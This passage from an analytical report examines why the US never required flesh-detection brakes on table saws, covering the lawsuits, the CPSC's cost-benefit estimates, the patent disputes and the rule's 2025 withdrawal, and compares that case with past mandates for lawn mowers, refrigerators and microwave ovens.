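and it came to $753 per saw, against an added cost that the Seventh Circuit (2013) put at $50 to $150. He assumed that flesh detection prevents 90% of injuries. At first he based this on Gass's word that it works in the vast majority of cases, and later on estimates of how often it fails because the saw is off, the user has disabled the detection or the hand is moving too fast. Even if the true share were half that, the benefit would come to about $375 a saw, which is still more than twice the top of the court's range.

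### The suits that makers won

A simple count of the makers' court victories makes them look much more informative than they are. Brandon Stollings lost an index finger and parts of other fingers in 2007 when a Ryobi saw kicked back. In 2012 a jury found for Ryobi, and for a year the verdict seemed to offset the industry's loss in Osorio. Then the Seventh Circuit threw the verdict out and ordered a new trial. Ryobi's lawyer had spent more than half of his opening statement claiming that Stollings's lawyer, who had filed over 90 such suits, was in a "joint venture" with Gass to force toolmakers to pay royalties. The judges thought it fair to question Gass's motives, since he had an obvious interest in the outcome even though he testified without pay, but the motives of Stollings's lawyer had nothing to do with whether the saw was defective. The new trial had not taken place by mid-2014.

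Stollings had removed the blade guard, and Ryobi said this caused the accident. But according to the appeal record, Ryobi's former chief engineer testified that he had taken the guard off his own saw at home.

Makers won Todd McKeague's case outright, but the court made no finding about the saw's design. In *McKeague v. One World Technologies, Inc* (2017), the First Circuit upheld the dismissal because his lawyers had repeatedly missed deadlines, including an extended one that the judge gave them out of sympathy. They had not hired an expert in time.

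William Anderson, the plaintiff in the Florida case, had lost three fingers on a Ryobi saw whose guard his brother had taken off. The jury agreed that the design was defective but put 75% of the blame on Anderson, which reduced his judgment to $26,949.37. The full damages must have been only about $108,000. The judge would not let Ryobi tell the jury that its saw met the UL standard, because the standard dealt with guards and not flesh detection. That ruling was useful to other plaintiffs in the same court.

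### The antitrust suit

In February 2014 SawStop sued nearly two dozen toolmakers and related companies, alleging that they had conspired to keep its invention off the market. It said they had agreed at the trade group's annual meeting in October 2001 that either all of them would take licences or none would, and that they then chose none. It also accused them of rigging UL's standards.

A trial judge dismissed all of SawStop's claims. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims about standards because it saw only ordinary participation in a lawful process. But it revived the boycott claim against several makers, because SawStop had named a time, a place, six participants and a vote, and the companies shared a motive. The court warned that the claim might still fail later. The makers won in 2016 because SawStop had sued too late, and the Fourth Circuit upheld that decision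 in 2018.

The time limit was four years. SawStop said it learned of the vote only in February 2010, when Peot described it on the witness stand in Osorio's trial. The judges answered that the company had known enough by December 2003 at the latest, when the government published a notice of the makers' joint venture. It also counted against Gass that he had told a newspaper in 2004 that saw makers were colluding, and had asked a law firm in 2006 about suing them. The firm thought he might have a good claim but warned that the time limit could be a problem.

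So no court ever decided whether there was a boycott. The timing of the refusals mostly fits one, but S-B Power Tool had ended its talks in September 2001, before the meeting. Accounts of what the meeting agreed also differ. SawStop's complaint describes a pact to refuse licences, while the 2018 ruling, which draws on documents and testimony gathered since, describes a vote to pool test data and build a rival system together. Companies may lawfully try to design around a patent, and the makers' dislike of royalties would explain why they wanted to. They may also have agreed to turn Gass down. Peot's testimony makes that more likely than Gass's word alone would, but it falls well short of proving it.

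### What the suits changed in the shops

The lawsuits did not put flesh detection on ordinary saws. The Verdict counted more than 20 makers of table saws in 2014, four years after the Boston verdict, and only SawStop sold one with the feature. Bosch then released the REAXX. The company had faced a suit over flesh detection since 2006, so litigation may have influenced the decision, but SawStop used its patents to get the REAXX barred from the US market in 2017. Buyers who want the feature have had to pay for a SawStop or, more recently, a saw from the top of Felder's range. Bench saws, which start at $129, make up about 79% of sales.

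The verdicts had so little effect partly because they were small compared with the cost of adding flesh detection to every saw. At Ryobi's internal figure of just under $100 a saw, Osorio's $1.5 million would have paid for it on about 15,000 saws, and Anderson's judgment on about 270. Americans owned more than eight million table saws. Stollings's lawyer had brought some 90 cases, at a time when about 30,000 people a year were going to hospital with table saw injuries. Private settlements and legal fees will have added to the makers' costs, perhaps by a lot. But Graham's $753 was spread among the injured, their employers and their health insurers, and the makers seem to have paid only a small part of it.

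Saws did become somewhat safer in a cheaper way. New ones came with a riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade that holds the cut open and so helps prevent kickback. It can stay on the saw when the user takes the guard off. This Is Carpentry's *Hot News Flash* (2010) reported in the week after the Boston verdict that riving knives were already standard on all new table saws, so the verdict did not bring about the change. The knives came in through UL's voluntary standard, which required them and a new modular guard from January 2010. The industry began work on that guard in 2004, soon after Gass petitioned the CPSC. SawStop alleged in its complaint that the makers' joint research was a "smokescreen" meant to keep the agency away. If that is even partly true, the threat of a rule did more to make saws safer than the lawsuits did.

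The trade group's estimates suggest a slower change than the carpenters' magazine did. It estimated that 80% of the bench saws sold in 2017 had the new guard and riving knife, but only a quarter of the big cabinet saws did. The CPSC estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend over that period in either the total or amputations. Many old saws were still in use, which would hide some of the benefit. But injured people who had the new guard seem to have taken it off about as often as those who had the old one.

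## Why the United States has not required flesh detection on table saws

Stephen Gass asked the CPSC for a rule in April 2003, and the agency formally gave up on one in September 2025. In between, it published three notices, ran four studies of table saw injuries and twice estimated that a rule would do far more good than harm. Opponents objected mostly to the patents and the price, and both objections had merit. But the case for a rule was also weakened by a conflict in the agency's own data over whether newer blade guards were already preventing most of the injuries. The agency knew about this conflict and never resolved it.

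### From petition to withdrawal

The first delay was largely administrative. The commissioners voted to grant the petition in July 2006, more than three years after receiving it. Four days later, according to the CPSC's *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019), the Commission lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. It published its first rulemaking notice in October 2011 and received about 1,600 comments.

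The staff then had trouble finding out which types of saw were injuring people, and how. They interviewed patients in 2014 and 2015, but the answers depended on who asked the questions. A 2016 study could not identify the type of saw in 62% of its cases. Only the study of 2017 injuries produced usable national figures.

UL could have made a federal rule unnecessary by adding flesh detection to its voluntary standard. The first ballot failed in April 2015 by 14 votes to 7, and the second failed the next year by 12 to 5. CPSC staff attributed the failures partly to the saw makers, who objected to the requirement and thought it was underdeveloped. The voluntary standard therefore still required only guards and riving knives, and the Power Tool Institute could argue that the law obliged the CPSC to rely on that standard.

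The Commission proposed its rule in May 2017. About 66 of the 437 comments supported it. In October 2023 the Commission voted 3–1 for a revised version that would give makers 36 months to comply after a final rule came out. Commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. voted for it but thought the wait was far too long because he estimated it would mean 150,000 more injuries. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) urged the agency to finish quickly.

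The CPSC did not finish the table saw rule before its leadership changed. Peter Feldman, who had cast the only vote against proposing it in 2023, was acting chairman when the agency announced the withdrawal in August 2025. The formal notice, in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on September 29. The Commission did not dispute any of the injury or cost figures in the notice, and its only stated reason was that it no longer intended to issue a rule. Any future rule would need a new proposal.

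### The test

The 2023 version kept the limit of a 3.5-millimetre cut at an approach speed of one metre per second. A finger moving at that speed travels 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 milliseconds. The new version added that the blade must be at its full height, where it cuts deepest, and that the probe must approach from the front, 15 millimetres above the table. The CPSC had derived the limit from UL's work on finger wounds and expected cuts within it to miss the nerves and arteries, so that the user would not need surgery.

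The choice of test speed has weaker support. The staff believed that hands seldom approach a blade at more than 0.368 metres per second, even in kickback, which would make the test demanding, but that figure came from Gass. The trade group also wanted tests at higher speeds, which UL's failed proposals had included. The staff replied that these would add nothing, because the depth of the cut rises in proportion to speed.

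Industry criticism improved the test. The 2017 draft set the probe's speed in a "radial" direction, towards the centre of the blade. Bosch pointed out that a maker could exploit this by bringing the probe in at an angle that produced a shallow cut, and the CPSC rewrote the clause.

The rule left the choice of probe open because different saws may sense different things. A saw that detects skin electrically needs a probe that conducts electricity like a body, and one that uses a camera to detect hands needs a probe that looks like a hand.

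### What the CPSC thought a rule was worth

The CPSC expected the rule to prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 injuries a year. It counted 26,501 emergency department cases from the 2017 study and used its model to add 22,675 injuries treated elsewhere. The total covers every medically treated blade injury in the country, so the rule could not have had its full effect until all the older saws had worn out. CPSC staff estimated that bench saws last 10 years on average and cabinet saws last 24.

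The staff valued these injuries at $3.97 billion a year, or about $80,650 each. Amputations made up 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. Medical bills and lost work accounted for 31% of the total, and the other 69% was pain and suffering, which the staff estimated from jury awards.

To compare this with the price of a safer saw, they worked out the injury cost per saw:

annual cost per saw = annual cost of injuries / saws in use

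For bench saws that is $2.198 billion divided by 5.35 million, or $411 a year. Over ten years, with future years discounted at 3%, that adds up to $3,503. The staff then assumed that flesh detection would prevent 90% of the cost. John Graham had used the same share for much the same reasons, including that users must switch the detection off to cut aluminium or very wet wood.

They expected a bench saw to cost between $193 and $651 more to make, with the low figure from SawStop and the high one from the industry. Replacing cartridges and blades after each stop would add $118 over the saw's life. They also counted the loss to people who would have bought a saw at the old price but not at the new one. This loss was large at the high estimate, because table saw sales would fall by half. They left out royalties, which transfer money between companies without using up resources.

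| Type of saw | Injury cost over its life | Benefit at 90% | Added cost, low | Added cost, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,503 | $3,153 | $338 | $1,210 |
| Contractor | $5,750 | $5,175 | $531 | $1,376 |
| Cabinet | $12,865 | $11,579 | $576 | $1,276 |

Multiplying these figures by expected sales gave net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The CPSC mistakenly subtracted costs from the first column of benefits instead of the 90% column. The corrected range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, so the estimated benefits still exceed the costs.

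The split of injuries between types of saw is less certain. Cabinet saws account for 9% of the injuries but 28% of the cost, which suggests that a few severe cases had a large effect on the cost figures. The Power Tool Institute also points out that in a CPSC survey for 2007 and 2008, cabinet saws accounted for 69% of injuries and bench saws for about 10%, nearly the reverse of the 2017 result. The CPSC later discounted that survey.

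The CPSC and the trade group disagree most about how often the brake fires. The CPSC used SawStop's figure of once every nine years, while the trade group says it fires more than once a year, mostly in false alarms. At the trade group's prices, each firing costs the owner $155 to $210. One firing a year would raise the high cost estimate for a bench saw to between $2,400 and $2,900, which is close to the benefit of $3,153 but still below it.

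The trade group also cites an outside review, whose author it does not name, that found a net loss of $388.3 million a year. Much of the difference from the CPSC's estimate comes from the group's belief that the new guards are already reducing injuries, which, if true, would make the CPSC's calculations badly wrong.

### The guard puzzle

The old guard was a single unit, so when the user had to take it off for some cuts, the part that prevents kickback came off too. The newer modular guard lets the user remove the cover and leave the riving knife in place. In the 2017 study, the CPSC estimated 60.76 injuries per 10,000 saws with old guards, more than seven times the 8.19 per 10,000 with new ones.

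Suppose the new guard really does cut the risk to a seventh. If a share s of all saws in use has one, total injuries should fall to

(1 − s) + s/7

of their old level. With new guards on half the saws, that is 57%. The staff believed that 3.9 million of the 6.9 million saws in use in 2017 had them, which gives 52%. Emergency departments had treated about 34,000 blade injuries a year from 2004 to 2009, so the 2017 count should have been around 17,500.

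The CPSC's estimate was 31,300 table saw injuries, with a 95% confidence interval of 25,800 to 36,700, so sampling error cannot explain the absence of a drop of that size. From 2010 to 2021 the annual estimate stayed between 29,500 and 34,600, and the staff found no trend in hospital admissions or injuries per saw either. The Power Tool Institute found a 9.3% decline between 2002–2006 and 2016–2021, but in the CPSC's series most of the decline came between 2008 and 2010, when the new guards had been on sale for three years at most.

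The CPSC favors the explanation that people take the new guards off. Of the 25 injuries on saws known to have come with a modular guard, 22 (88%) happened when the guard was not in use, compared with 91 of 102 (89%) on saws with the old type. Removal would explain the flat count well enough, although 25 cases are few. But if owners of new saws remove the guard just as often, it is harder to understand why they get hurt a seventh as often. The riving knife stays on and helps prevent kickback, but by the industry's own figures only 17% of accidents involved kickback.

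The ratio may be wrong. The staff estimated the number of saws in use from sales and expected lifetimes, and by 2023 they had raised their figure for 2017 from 6.9 million to 8.2 million. If all the extra saws had old guards, the ratio drops to about five. The staff also could not tell which guard the saw came with in a fifth of the injuries. If all of those injuries happened on saws with new guards, the ratio falls below three. With both changes, it falls below two, and the formula predicts about 26,000 injuries in 2017, just inside the confidence interval. These assumptions are extreme, but milder errors in the same direction would explain a good part of the discrepancy.

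Injury rates also depend on who owns which saw. A cabinetmaker may run a twenty-year-old machine for hours a day, while someone who bought a cheap saw to build a deck may hardly use it again. If heavy users keep their old saws, the new ones will show few injuries per saw whatever guard they have, and the national total will barely change. Gass and the trade group, who disagree about most things, both told the CPSC to measure risk by hours of use. Cautious people may also be more likely to buy a new saw. Differences between owners, together with some error in the estimates of saws in use, probably explain most of the conflict.

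If the guards were working, people would have had to saw about 80% more wood, with no increase in the number of saws, to cancel the expected fall.

In the trade group's own comparison, based on accidents reported to its members, the new guards cut the injury rate by a factor of 3.5. But makers seem to hear about very few accidents. The group applied its members' reports to all the bench saws in the country and got 74 documented injuries. In 2017, the CPSC's sample hospitals alone recorded 654 blade injuries on table saws of all types.

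In 2019 the CPSC's staff said they were "unable to explain" the conflict. They asked the Commission for a survey of saw users alongside a new injury study. They expected the survey to cost at least $1 million, which is small compared with the rule's claimed benefits of more than $1 billion a year. Four years later the Commission was still using the 2017 study, and it resolved the conflict by relying on the national trend.

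The answer mattered in law because the CPSC cannot override a voluntary standard that deals with the risk adequately. It mattered as much to the cost-benefit estimate, because buyers of new saws already get the new guard. If the seven-to-one ratio is right, a new saw carries roughly a quarter of the average risk, and the benefit of adding flesh detection to a bench saw falls from $3,153 to about $850, which is within the range of the added cost. The CPSC conceded that on this assumption the net benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive", which is a weak case for a federal mandate.

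Its fallback argument was that tens of thousands of people were still getting hurt, whichever guard was better. But if the 2017 study is right, most of them were using old saws, which a rule for new saws would not have affected.

### Patents

Opponents of the rule could point to what had happened to Bosch. SawStop had complained about the REAXX to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents, and in January 2017 the commission barred imports of the saw for infringing two SawStop patents. The CPSC proposed its rule less than four months later, so other makers could reasonably wonder how to comply without SawStop's permission. SawStop licensed the two patents to Bosch in August 2018, on terms that neither company has published. Bosch never resumed sales, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*.

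The CPSC answered that the rule required a result, not a particular mechanism, that some patents had expired, and that Felder had developed another method. But Felder sells its system only on expensive industrial machines. Another alternative, Altendorf's camera system, reportedly adds more than $15,000 to the price of a saw.

The CPSC had no power to make SawStop share its patents. In 2019 TTS Tooltechnic Systems, the German company that had bought SawStop, told the agency that it was open to licensing them if the agency adopted a rule. It would not work out terms until a rule looked likely, because doing so would be slow and expensive. Opponents did not want a rule until they had seen the terms.

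SawStop tried to break this deadlock in February 2024 by promising, in a statement carried by Industry Today, to give up US patent 9,724,840 on the day a rule took effect. It said opponents had identified that patent as their main obstacle. The Power Tool Institute was not reassured. It counted about 75 active patents, some lasting into the 2030s, and argued that a few were broad enough to cover almost any saw that reacts quickly to contact. When Feldman asked SawStop whether the rule would require any of its patents, the company replied that it did not know. The offer became even less convincing in May 2024, when SawStop sued Felder, whose system the CPSC had cited as evidence of competition.

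The trade group says the saw makers' joint venture developed a system that reacts faster than SawStop's and costs less to reset. If so, engineering problems did not keep the makers from adopting flesh detection. They may well have been right to fear a patent suit, which the group expects would cost each side $7 million to $10 million, but that fear should fade as the patents expire.

### Price and choice

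Supporters and opponents of a rule cite cost estimates that favor their side. The Power Tool Institute says a rule would add $900 to $1,000 to the price of a bench saw, apparently by comparing SawStop's shop prices with those of cheaper saws. The National Consumers League's *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) puts the added cost at $37 to $57 for a bench saw, and at $30 million to $35 million a year for all consumers. That total is the same as the CPSC's earlier estimate for royalties alone, so it probably leaves out the cost of hardware. The CPSC forecast in 2023 that bench saw prices could rise by $285 to $700 and that the cheapest would cost $400 or more.

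The critics who argued from free choice had a better case than the headline benefits suggest. Most of those benefits come from sparing people the pain of an injury, and Joseph Mohorovic thought buyers were entitled to accept that risk for themselves. Without pain and suffering, the benefit for a bench saw falls to a little under $1,000, again within the range of the cost. But the person who gets hurt did not always choose the saw, as with Carlos Osorio, whose employer had bought the one that injured him.

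A narrower rule might have partly answered this objection. The government's advocate for small businesses suggested letting makers sell ordinary saws as long as they also offered one with flesh detection. The CPSC replied that this would prevent fewer injuries and be harder to enforce. It also considered exempting contractor and cabinet saws, to spare the small firms that make them. Exempting bench saws instead would have kept the $150 saw on sale and preserved 40% to 60% of the estimated net benefits, although that estimate relies on the doubtful figure for cabinet saws.

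The trade group also claims that people using a SawStop touch the blade almost five times as often as other users, because they feel safe and leave the guard off. The comparison is weak, since every contact on a SawStop destroys a cartridge, while a nick on an ordinary saw may go unreported. SawStop had given the CPSC data on more than 7,000 activations, none of which involved a severe injury. Even if its customers are more careless, they seem to avoid severe injuries.

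### State bills

The CPSC shows no sign of trying again. In September 2026, still under Feldman, it was removing old provisions from its rulebook. A federal standard would have overridden any state rule that differed from it, so without one, states are free to act.

California tried first, with a 2012 bill that would have required flesh detection on new table saws from 2015. Popular Woodworking reported that the bill passed a state senate committee. It never became law. Gass had given more than $40,000 to state legislators' campaigns, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*.

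The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5281* (2026) would require flesh detection on table saws from January 2027, using the federal test and its 3.5-millimetre limit. It covers only saws that plug into the wall, so battery saws would be exempt. It also exempts any company that cannot get a necessary patent licence on fair terms. That answers the complaint about monopoly, but it would let SawStop's owner exempt its competitors by refusing them licences. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) showed the bill and a similar state House bill still in committee in June.

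## Do mandates reduce injuries? Lawn mower blade brakes and door interlocks

Nobody can check the forecast behind the table saw rule, because the rule never took effect, but such a check is possible for walk-behind lawn mowers. Their blades also injured tens of thousands of Americans a year, and since June 30, 1982 a federal standard has required new mowers to stop the blade soon after the user lets go. The standard probably prevented many injuries, but the number is much less certain because the counts from before and after it cover different things.

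On most rotary mowers built before the standard, the blade turned for as long as the engine ran. CPSC's *Power Lawnmowers* describes a common accident in which wet clippings jammed the discharge chute, where cut grass comes out, and the owner reached in to clear it. The manual said to shut off the engine first, but many owners left it running to avoid having to restart it. The blades typically moved at about 200 miles an hour. From 1977 data, the CPSC estimated 77,000 blade injuries a year, including 7,300 finger amputations and 2,600 toe amputations.

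### The industry asks for a rule

In August 1973 the mower makers' trade group, the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute, petitioned the new Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a mandatory standard and offered its own voluntary standard as the text. The idea presumably appealed to mower makers because the rule would have bound every competitor but required little change from firms that already complied. The CPSC (1974) reported that it agreed to write a standard but would not adopt the industry's.

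The CPSC invited outsiders to draft a standard and chose Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. It contributed $66,745 towards the work (CPSC, 1974), and representatives of industry and consumers sat on the drafting committees. The draft arrived in July 1975 and covered almost all mower hazards, including thrown stones, burns and electric shock. The CPSC did not propose a version of it until May 1977. A year later it set the other hazards aside to deal with blade contact on walk-behind mowers, and it issued that part of the standard in February 1979. By then, the trade group that had asked for a standard was preparing to challenge this one in court.

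### How the safeguards work

The main safeguard is a dead-man control, usually a bar on the handle. The blade can turn only while the user holds the control, and it must stop within three seconds of release. A second control prevents the blade from restarting by accident. Makers could meet the three-second limit by stopping the engine or by fitting a brake-clutch, which disconnects and brakes the blade while the engine keeps running.

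The three-second limit was a compromise between safety and cost. Researchers had timed how long people took to get from the handle to the blade. In one small CPSC experiment, people who walked straight there averaged 2.81 seconds at a casual pace and 1.79 seconds when they hurried. Going round the front of the mower to reach the chute took 4.25 seconds at a casual pace. A blade that took the full three seconds to stop could therefore still be moving when many people reached it. A shorter limit would have protected more of them, but faster brakes cost more.

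The other safeguard, a shield, protects feet while the user is holding the handle. To test it, an engineer pushes a model foot under the back of the mower, across a 120-degree arc, and checks whether the foot can touch the blade. CPSC's *Engineering Test Manual* (1985) says to push until the housing lifts or the force reaches four pounds, then pull the foot out with its toe tilted up. The manual also calls for timing ten blade stops after the mower has run at full speed for at least six minutes.

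The CPSC's model foot, or probe, could not reach everywhere a real foot could. Persensky and Ramey (1977), in *Power Lawn Mowers*, photographed 201 people sliding their feet under a mock mower housing and compared the movements with three existing probes. For each probe, every participant could reach at least one point that it missed. The British probe came closest to matching real feet, and the CPSC used it. A probe based on the reach of the longest and most flexible feet would have fully protected about three-quarters of the group or slightly more.

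### Southland Mower

The trade group sued to overturn the standard, and so did John Hayward, a consumer who thought it was too weak. The Fifth Circuit upheld nearly all of the standard in *Southland Mower Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980).

The industry's main argument was that the three-second rule dictated a design, although the law preferred performance standards. The judges disagreed because two existing mechanisms could pass the test and makers were free to invent others. The industry also called brake-clutches unreliable. One maker had tested five clutch designs on 19 mowers, and none of the mowers lasted the full 250 hours, but the clutch manufacturer blamed a mismatch with slow-running engines. The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for federal agencies, had run 50 mowers with another design for four months without a failure. The court found it most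 convincing that at least two companies were already selling mowers that met the limit.

Hayward wanted a limit of two seconds or less. The court answered that a standard does not have to protect everyone, and that the agency could consider the price of faster brakes.

The judges struck down only the foot-probe test at the discharge chute. In a nonrandom sample of 36 foot injuries, only one had happened at the chute while the user was holding the handle. The judges would not let the agency regulate based on one accident, even though the industry's voluntary standard included a chute test.

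The CPSC required shielded mowers to roll over bumps without catching, because owners took off shields that caught. The industry argued that these owners had chosen the risk, which is close to Joseph Mohorovic's later defence of the cheap table saw. The court also held that the agency could regulate against foreseeable misuse, and it saw no evidence that owners understood how likely an injury was. Under this ruling, an agency that expects people to remove a safeguard can require one that gives them less reason to.

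### Congress loosens the standard

The CPSC had applied the same reasoning to the blade control. If letting go of the handle stopped the engine, the owner of a pull-cord mower would have to pull the cord again after every pause, and might disable the control instead. The 1979 standard therefore allowed controls that stopped the engine only on mowers with a powered starter. Other mowers needed a clutch to stop the blade while the engine kept running.

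In 1981, through a budget act, Congress told the CPSC to allow mowers whose engines stop and must be restarted by hand. These mowers must have either a starting control within 24 inches of the top of the handle, so that the owner stands away from the blade, or a foot shield all the way around. The agency had previously rejected this and other alternatives as unfeasible or less effective.

The change probably saved buyers money. The agency had expected the clutch approach to add $32.50 to the price of a manual-start mower, while its estimates for a control bar, a second control and a brake total $10.50 to $12.50. It is unknown whether owners disabled the cheaper version more often. The change came before the standard's performance requirements took effect, so any fall in injuries after June 1982 happened under the weaker version.

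### The forecast

The CPSC expected the 1979 standard to save $211 million a year in injury costs and to add $35 to the price of a typical mower. It expected the standard to prevent or lessen about 60,000 of the 77,000 injuries, and to prevent 6,800 of the 7,300 finger amputations. That amputation forecast is hard to reconcile with the timing experiments, unless most victims had walked round to the chute or had reached in without meaning to stop the blade.

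The CPSC calculated the injury cost per mower as it later did for table saws, dividing the $253 million annual cost of injuries by the 40 million mowers in use to get a little over $6.30 a year. It expected the standard to remove 83% of that cost, saving about $5.30 a year. Spread over the mower's eight-year life, the $35 cost came to about $4.40 a year, so the owner gained about 90 cents a year.

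This margin is narrow. If future savings are discounted by 5% a year, eight years of them are worth about $34, slightly less than the mower's added price. But the agency had left out pain and suffering, which made up most of the benefits in its later table saw estimate. Without pain and suffering, flesh detection on a bench saw would have had benefits of 0.8 to 2.9 times its cost, and the mower standard about 1.0 to 1.2 times. The economic case for the mower rule was no stronger than the case for the saw rule.

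The trade group calculated that a complying mower would save only 70 cents in its first year, because seven-eighths of the mowers in use would still be old ones. The court recognized the mistake, since people who buy the new mower pay for the safeguard and get its full protection, whatever mowers other people use. National injuries would still fall slowly, by about an eighth of the eventual reduction each year.

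### The injury counts

After 1982 the numbers look like a success. The forecast started from 77,000 injuries a year, and the CPSC estimated some 37,000 for 1986. But the first figure covers only blade injuries, and the second covers emergency department cases of every kind, including burns and stones in the eye. The published counts differ in other ways too:

| Period | What the figure covers | Injuries a year |
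|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | Emergency departments, power mowers and garden tractors | 60,500 |
| 1975 | All power mowers | 178,000 |
| 1977 | Blade contact on walk-behind mowers | 77,000 |
| 1986 | Emergency departments, walk-behind mowers, any cause | 37,000 |
| 2001 | Emergency departments, recorded as powered walk-behind mowers | 12,510 |
| 2001 | Emergency departments, type of mower not recorded | 62,460 |
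| 2013–15 | Emergency departments, walk-behind mowers, any cause | 35,000 |

The 1975 figure, which Persensky and Ramey took from a CPSC profile of power mowers, is nearly three times the emergency department count from two years earlier. It almost certainly includes people treated outside emergency departments, and the 77,000 figure probably does too. Blade contact caused 64% of walk-behind mower injuries, so 77,000 blade injuries would mean about 120,000 injuries of all kinds. That is twice the number that emergency departments had recorded for all power mowers and garden tractors.

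Comparing 1977 with 1986 requires an estimate of how many of those 120,000 people went to an emergency department. In 2001 the CPSC's model estimated that all medically treated injuries on powered walk-behind mowers were about 2.5 times the number treated in emergency departments. If the same ratio held in 1977, there were about 47,000 emergency cases that year, and the number had fallen 22% to 37,000 by 1986. That is close to the fall of about 25% that the forecast implied. Preventing 77% of blade injuries should eventually reduce all walk-behind injuries by about 49%, and roughly half of the mowers in use by 1986 would have been new enough to comply.

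The close match is partly luck. With a ratio of about 1.9, which the CPSC later used for table saws, the fall would be 43%, more than the standard could have caused by then. With a ratio of 3.25, there would be no fall.

The later figures are no easier to use. CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers* gives an average of 35,000 injuries a year for 2013 to 2015, when hardly any mowers made before 1982 can still have been in use. That is barely lower than in 1986, although there were probably more mowers. Hospital coding could also hide a large change or make one appear where there was none. According to a CPSC review of garden equipment, five times as many cases in 2001 were coded as unspecified mowers as were coded as powered walk-behind mowers, so the true number for walk-behind mowers could be anywhere from 12,510 to about 75,000.

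Part of any fall in injuries could have happened without the standard. A household that bought a riding mower or hired someone to cut the grass would drop out of the walk-behind injury count, even though its old mower was no safer. CPSC's *Lawn Mower Safety* puts hospital-treated riding mower injuries at about 18,000 a year in the mid-1980s. Some patients may also have gone to clinics instead of hospitals, which would lower the hospital count. And some companies sold mowers with blade brakes before they had to, so not every brake was a result of the mandate.

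### Studies that tried to isolate the effect

The most direct test, *Labeling and performance standards for product safety* (1996) in the journal *Managerial & Decision Economics*, found that the three-second blade stop reduced injuries and that the warning label had no measurable effect. The label requirement began at the end of 1979 and the blade stop requirement in mid-1982, which helps separate their effects. The result fits the safety engineers' ranking of guards above warnings, but it is not a fair test of labels in general, because practically every mower already carried some kind of warning and the rule mostly replaced one label with another.

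Broader studies of the CPSC have been less encouraging. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) found no clear evidence that the agency's actions had made products safer, either in national accident figures or in hospital data on particular products. Any benefit was too small to estimate reliably. This is weak evidence about mowers, because the mower standard was three years old in 1985 and most mowers in use predated it.

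Studies that follow one rule as old products wear out have a better chance of detecting its effect. Magat and Moore did this for bicycles in *Consumer Product Safety Regulation in the United States and the United Kingdom*. After allowing for season and the existing trend, they found that accident rates fell as the share of bicycles meeting each country's rules rose. The declines were small but statistically significant, and they appeared in both countries and across a range of age groups.

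Leaving out such adjustments can exaggerate a regulator's success. Petty cites an assessment of the CPSC's first decade that concluded a consumer group had overstated the agency's effect by 155% because it had not controlled for other influences. The CPSC says the mower standard "substantially reduced" injuries but gives no number.

Patient Care Online's *Lawnmower injury risk uncut over 15 years* reports that mower injuries to American children stayed roughly level from 1990 to 2004, at 11.1 per 100,000 children a year. The standard may still have reduced injuries, because most mowers from before it had worn out by 1990, so the largest drop in injuries should have come earlier. The figure also includes riding mowers, and a dead-man control doesn't protect a child standing in front of a mower that someone is using.

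Chain saws complicate the case for mandates, because injuries fell without one. In 1985 the CPSC stopped working on a mandatory standard because it considered the industry's voluntary one adequate. By 2002, chain saw injuries treated in emergency departments had fallen by about half. Like the mower comparison, this one has no controls, but the drop is at least as large as any the mower counts can show. Makers of riding mowers also adopted a control that stops the blades when the driver leaves the seat, under a voluntary standard revised in 1986. Mandates can reduce injuries, but a voluntary standard may reduce them as much when nearly every maker follows it.

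### Refrigerators

Refrigerator doors once closed with a mechanical latch that opened only from outside. In the 1940s and 1950s, dozens of small children climbed into refrigerators, often discarded ones, pulled the door shut and suffocated. The Refrigerator Safety Act of August 1956 required new household refrigerators to open from inside. The federal test standard followed a year later, and the requirement took effect on October 30, 1958.

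It was not easy to design a release that a frightened two-year-old could use. In a 1958 *Pediatrics* paper, Katherine Bain and colleagues described tests with 201 children aged two to five in a mock refrigerator fitted with various releases. About a quarter of the children made little or no effort to get out. Others pushed, and when there was something to grasp, many tried to turn it like a doorknob. Makers can therefore meet the standard with a door that opens under a 15-pound push or with an inside knob that turns easily.

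Makers mostly switched to magnetic seals, which hold the door closed without a latch that could trap someone inside. Doors with these seals were on sale around when the act passed, so by that measure the adoption delay was only two or three years.

The federal law's effect on deaths is easier to infer from how the doors work than from death counts, because a child trapped inside a refrigerator can push open a magnetic door. But refrigerators last for decades, and the most dangerous ones were already in basements and dumps, so the rule for new units didn't cover them. Many states and towns also required people to remove the doors before throwing a refrigerator away, which makes it harder to tell how much of the decline in deaths came from the federal law.

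### Microwave ovens

A microwave oven that runs with its door open can heat the flesh of anyone nearby. Ovens had door switches before federal rules required them, but the switches could fail and the door seals could leak. A 1968 law gave the federal government authority to regulate radiation from electronic products, and the resulting standard covered microwave ovens made after October 6, 1971.

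The standard requires at least two interlocks, one of them out of reach of fingers and long objects, and no single failed part may disable all of them. Later amendments required a monitor in ovens made from August 1974. If an interlock fails, the monitor shuts the oven down, typically by blowing a fuse, and the oven stays off until someone repairs it. The standard also limits leakage, measured five centimetres from the surface, to 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale and 5 afterwards.

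Raytheon sold the first commercial microwave ovens in the late 1940s, and Amana's countertop model brought them into ordinary kitchens from 1967. Fewer than one in a hundred American households owned a microwave when the standard took effect. Regulators acted on measurements of leakage rather than waiting for many people to be injured. The most prominent objection afterwards came from Consumers Union, which in 1973 declined to recommend any of the ovens it had tested because it was not convinced that any leakage was safe.

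The rule came before most microwave ovens were sold, so regulators have no earlier injury rate for comparison. They can measure radiation leakage instead. The Food and Drug Administration says that most microwave injuries are burns from hot food, liquids and containers, and that the rare radiation injuries involved unusual circumstances or bad repairs. This suggests that the safeguard works, but nobody knows how many people would have been hurt without it.

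### Garage doors

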